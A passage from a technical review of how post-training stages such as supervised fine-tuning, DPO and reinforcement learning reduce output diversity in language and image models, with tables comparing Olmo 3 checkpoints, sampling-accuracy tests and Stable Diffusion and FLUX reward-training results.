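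The most likely cause is that a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* studies a policy that uses the same mix of strategies on every prompt. Suppose strategy A solves 90% of attempts on easy prompts and none on hard ones, while strategy B solves 10% on both, and one prompt in ten is hard. Moving from an even mix to 99% A raises average pass@1 from 46% to 80%. But success on a hard prompt drops from 5% per try to 0.1%, and average pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 91%. Even perfect optimization loses coverage here, because the policy can't use B only on the hard prompts.

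Shared parameters can also help. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning decays exponentially with the chain's length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 tries, but at 95% it succeeds about once in 13. If practice on shorter problems brings that improvement, the model will regularly solve problems that were out of reach at k = 256.

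Evidence since 2025 shows that training can both add to and reduce the set of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training and finds that some previously unsolved ones become solvable within 256 tries, while a growing number of others stop being solvable. A lower total of solvable problems therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. When training updated only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks. Updates on problems that the model already often solved could produce larger declines.

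That result seems to conflict with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which argues that training has nothing to reinforce on problems without a single correct sample, and proposes a curriculum to get past them. The two may be compatible, because a problem that the model solves 1% of the time usually yields no correct sample in eight attempts but still has about an 8% chance of yielding one in the next eight.

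According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the danger lies in problems where a correct answer is present but not dominant. The paper recommends reporting which problems the base model solved and the trained model no longer solves, which is more informative than comparing the two models' average scores.

The trade-off implied by the title *No Free Lunch* is not a general law, because there is at least one clear counterexample. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programs. The trained model outperformed its supervised starting model at every k, with 96.3% against 85.7% at k = 256. It solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position, that training mainly improves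 selection on problems the base model can already solve and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

The choice of algorithm also matters. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues measured a pass@32 of 0.875 for their base model and 0.767 after training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. Adding replay raised it to 0.850. Switching to MaxRL, which gives successes more weight when they are rare, also raised it to 0.850, but that figure comes from a single run. All these methods use the same right-or-wrong reward, so the reward alone can't have caused the drop.

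## Where diversity is lost in full post-training pipelines

A finished chat model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Not all of these stages use a KL penalty, so repetitive answers from the finished model are weak evidence on their own about the target formula. Researchers have to compare models before and after each stage to find out how much the reward step contributes.

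*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), an early study by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. It measured variety within a prompt (repeated answers to one request) and across prompts (answers to different requests). The main result, as summarized by Skobelev and colleagues, was that reinforcement learning reduced both kinds of variety by several measures on summarization but made no meaningful difference on instruction following.

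Comparing a supervised fine-tuned model with the same model after reinforcement learning isolates the effect of the reward step, but it can't separate the effect of the target distribution from that of the training dynamics. The comparison also misses any diversity that supervised fine-tuning had already removed. A drop in diversity doesn't show whether the missing summaries were good or bad.

### Three routes from one base model

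In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) started one stage earlier. They compared 13 released versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, including the base model and three lines of models trained from it.

The Think line, which reasons at length before answering, had a supervised stage that used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line, which answers directly, starts from the Think model after that stage and trains on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider set of sources. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The six RL-Zero models skip supervised training and DPO, and are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, so DPO is the only KL-regularized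 step.

The team drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and removed the reasoning traces before comparing them. A separate network turned each answer into a vector. The main measure, semantic distance, is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two answers' vectors, averaged over all pairs. The table shows changes in percentage points of the base model's distance.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
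|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure for supervised fine-tuning combines two stages. Instruct training started from the Think line's supervised model, which had 38% of the base model's variety, and training on broader data raised this to 62%. DPO then removed 23 percentage points, more than a third of the remaining variety. In the Think line, DPO removed only about a tenth.

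Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the state of the model before DPO. The target formula partly supports this, because reweighting can't remove much variety from a reference model that has little. Their gradient explanation is weaker, because they describe DPO's gradient as proportional to the gap in implied reward between the two answers, but it shrinks as the preferred answer's implied reward rises further above the other's.

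The two lines also used different preference pairs, about 200,000 for Think and 260,000 for Instruct. To separate the effect of the starting model from that of the data, someone would have to train both starting models on both sets of pairs. The same problem affects the paper's broader claim that data composition determines the collapse. The body of the paper claims only that collapse and data composition vary together.

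RL-Zero shows that maximizing reward without a KL penalty doesn't have to cause the total collapse that the objective allows. But most of the RL-Zero models hadn't changed much. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing KL penalties may be necessary to preserve more variety, but the Think and Instruct lines also had no penalty in their last stage and ended with little variety.

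### Fewer wrong answers or fewer good ones?

On six tasks with automatic checks, the team also measured distances among correct answers only. The next table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column is the drop in distance among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Task | Accuracy | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers | Ratio of drops |
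|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52% → 80% | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 48% → 71% | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 23% → 43% | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Format instructions (IFEval) | 45% → 82% | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 19% → 38% | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 18% → 81% | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

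On five of the six tasks, most of the narrowing also appears among correct answers. HumanEval is the exception, but its numbers are doubtful. The paper also reports that the base model solved only 14% of HumanEval problems in 16 tries, which is incompatible with an average accuracy of 18% on the same samples. For MBPP, the paper's text puts the share at only 38%, which these averages don't reproduce.

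DPO alone sometimes removed good answers without removing bad ones. In the Instruct line, it reduced the distance between correct answers from 0.110 to 0.067 on algebra and from 0.140 to 0.082 on geometry. Accuracy also fell, from 56% to 51% on algebra and from 26% to 23% on geometry. The reinforcement learning stage then raised accuracy to 71% on algebra and 43% on geometry, while the variety of correct answers changed little.

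The pattern was reversed on GSM8K, where DPO raised the distance among correct answers from 0.098 to 0.137 and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.074. The target formula allows an increase like DPO's if the reward favours answers that were rare under the reference model.

These comparisons have a selection problem. Measuring the distance between correct answers requires at least two of them, so each model's average covers only the prompts it solved at least twice. A more accurate model is therefore evaluated on a different and probably harder set of prompts.

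The narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling repeatedly. Majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. In a fairer comparison, between two models that both solved about 49% of the algebra problems, voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 points for the Think model with its reasoning switched off. The Think model's correct answers were half as varied as the RL-Zero model's.

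### What diversity scores miss

The average semantic distance between answers can be low for different reasons. If 15 of 16 answers are identical and the last is completely unrelated, the average pairwise distance is 0.125. It is also 0.125 if all 16 answers differ slightly, with a distance of 0.125 between every pair.

The paper also uses the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of dissimilar answers from the same similarities. It is the exponential of an entropy computed from the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. The score is 1.26 in the first case and 1.97 in the second, even though the 16 answers in the second case could all be paraphrases of one idea. The finished Olmo models averaged about 1.8, down from 3.4 for the base model, but a score near 2 doesn't mean that they typically gave two distinct answers.

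Word-based measures of diversity can rise while outputs become more alike in meaning. On creative writing prompts, the Think line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the semantic distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An automatic judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably poor writing. The team couldn't measure how much because they had no equivalent of the correct-answer filter for stories.

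Semantic distance can also miss disagreement between opinions, since "coffee is better than tea" and "tea is better than coffee" may have similar vectors. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, the Think and Instruct models had almost the same semantic distance, 0.091 and 0.090. Using a second network that classifies whether one text implies or contradicts another, Karouzos and colleagues found net contradiction among the Think model's answers but not among the Instruct model's. They can't tell whether the Think model was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent.

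To test the answer format, the team also made the Think models skip their reasoning. They concluded that this restored no diversity, so the collapse must lie in the weights. The measures support this on most tasks, but on summaries of Reddit posts the semantic distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose on both sets of news summaries. Quality fell sharply on the Reddit summaries, which beat the human-written references 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%. Much of the regained variety may therefore have come from bad summaries.

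### Drawing from a known distribution

Counting good answers is easier when the prompt states how often each should appear. Jang and colleagues also ran their sampling test on OLMo-2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, after each training stage. They again measured error as the total variation distance from the requested distribution.

| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
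| DPO | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

DPO accounts for about 44% of the total increase and supervised fine-tuning for about 41%. As with Olmo 3, comparing successive checkpoints isolates the effect of the DPO stage but not of β or the preference data. The errors also reflect more than narrowness. One target gave five options probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and a model that chose evenly among all five would have an error of 0.4 despite spreading its choices more widely than the target.

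Two further tests support the view that instruction training causes much of the damage. Qwen2.5-Coder, which received more pretraining without instruction tuning, had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version. In the second test, which involved no reward step, the team moved OLMo-2's weights along the line from the base model to the supervised model. The error rose from 0.236 to 0.317 over that distance, and to 0.410 when they went 25% further.

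When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls, although it could describe such distributions almost perfectly. Every option given positive probability in the prompt was valid, so the lost answers can't be explained as removed mistakes. On some prompts, the log-probabilities of its two leading answers differed by 14 nats. Restoring a 70–30 split from that gap would take a sampling temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2. OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-4o's training to attribute the gap to a particular stage.

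### Too uniform or too varied

Supervised fine-tuning removed much of the variety from Olmo 3, but it doesn't have to. Skobelev and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning without any reward step, again dividing the similarity among a model's answers by the similarity among people's. In the simplest case, similarity is the chance that two answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and one below 1 means it is too varied.

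Limited data can make a model's answers either less varied or more varied than people's. Suppose people split evenly between coffee and tea, so two people chosen at random give the same answer 50% of the time. If small samples lead half of the fine-tuned models to a 70–30 split and the other half to 30–70, the models are right on average, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time, which is 1.16 times the human rate. But a model that starts with its probability spread over ten drinks is too varied until it learns that people choose only two.

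The team proves that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. For example, if the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes this divergence, so with enough data and a good fit, the model's variety must approach the people's.

Experiments supported this. More fine-tuning on survey responses brought the ratio close to 1 for four language models on three surveys. On programming problems, the ratio moved toward 1 both for models that started out too varied and for those that started out too uniform. The programming result covers programs that could be parsed, which can still be wrong, so some of the excess variety may have been errors.

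Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the variety of its examples, and reasoning traces from two related teacher models are probably much less varied than human text. Most of the loss of diversity in Olmo 3's Think line therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on these traces, before any KL-regularized step.

### Reward training on image models

Image generators allow a more direct test because researchers can apply the reward step without first fine-tuning on demonstrations. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two versions of Stable Diffusion, with and without a KL penalty. The rewards came from PickScore and HPSv2, two models that predict which images people prefer. The table gives Vendi Scores for the images, with average rewards in brackets.

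| Model and reward | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.5, PickScore | 79.0 (0.27) | 36.9 (0.59) | 43.7 (0.55) |
| Version 1.5, HPSv2 | 79.0 (0.30) | 40.8 (0.54) | 44.1 (0.60) |
| Version 3.5, PickScore | 72.7 (0.17) | 36.2 (0.74) | 39.1 (0.74) |
| Version 3.5, HPSv2 | 72.7 (0.23) | 33.8 (0.77) | 35.7 (0.79) |

Reward training alone removed about half the variety. The KL penalty prevented 5% to 16% of the loss seen in the unpenalized runs. Version 1.5 is the cleaner test, because *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists version 3.5 as already trained with DPO. The table has only one penalty setting per case, so it doesn't show how much variety a larger β would preserve.

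Tan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on another image model, FLUX.dev, with a KL weight of 0.001. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The Vendi Score fell from 5.14 to 2.82 without the KL penalty and to 3.64 with it. The penalty reduced the loss of variety by about a third, but it also reduced the gain in PickScore by nearly 60%.

Their main finding is that a common measure of variety can stay constant while the outputs collapse. These models turn random noise into an image through a series of steps. At each step, the network computes the centre of a bell curve, and the program adds noise of a fixed size. The measure is the entropy of each step, which depends only on the size of the noise, so it stays the same however the network changes. A model can produce nearly the same portrait from every starting point without any change in this entropy. An entropy bonus on the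 steps therefore does nothing to make the portraits more varied.

Tan and colleagues instead rewarded variety in the features that an image-recognition network extracts. One version matched the KL-penalized model's PickScore of 0.233, with a Vendi Score of 6.72 compared with 3.64. It also scored higher on separate automatic measures of aesthetics and human preference. This result suggests that ordinary reward training had discarded many good images along with the bad ones, although images have no equivalent of a correct answer.
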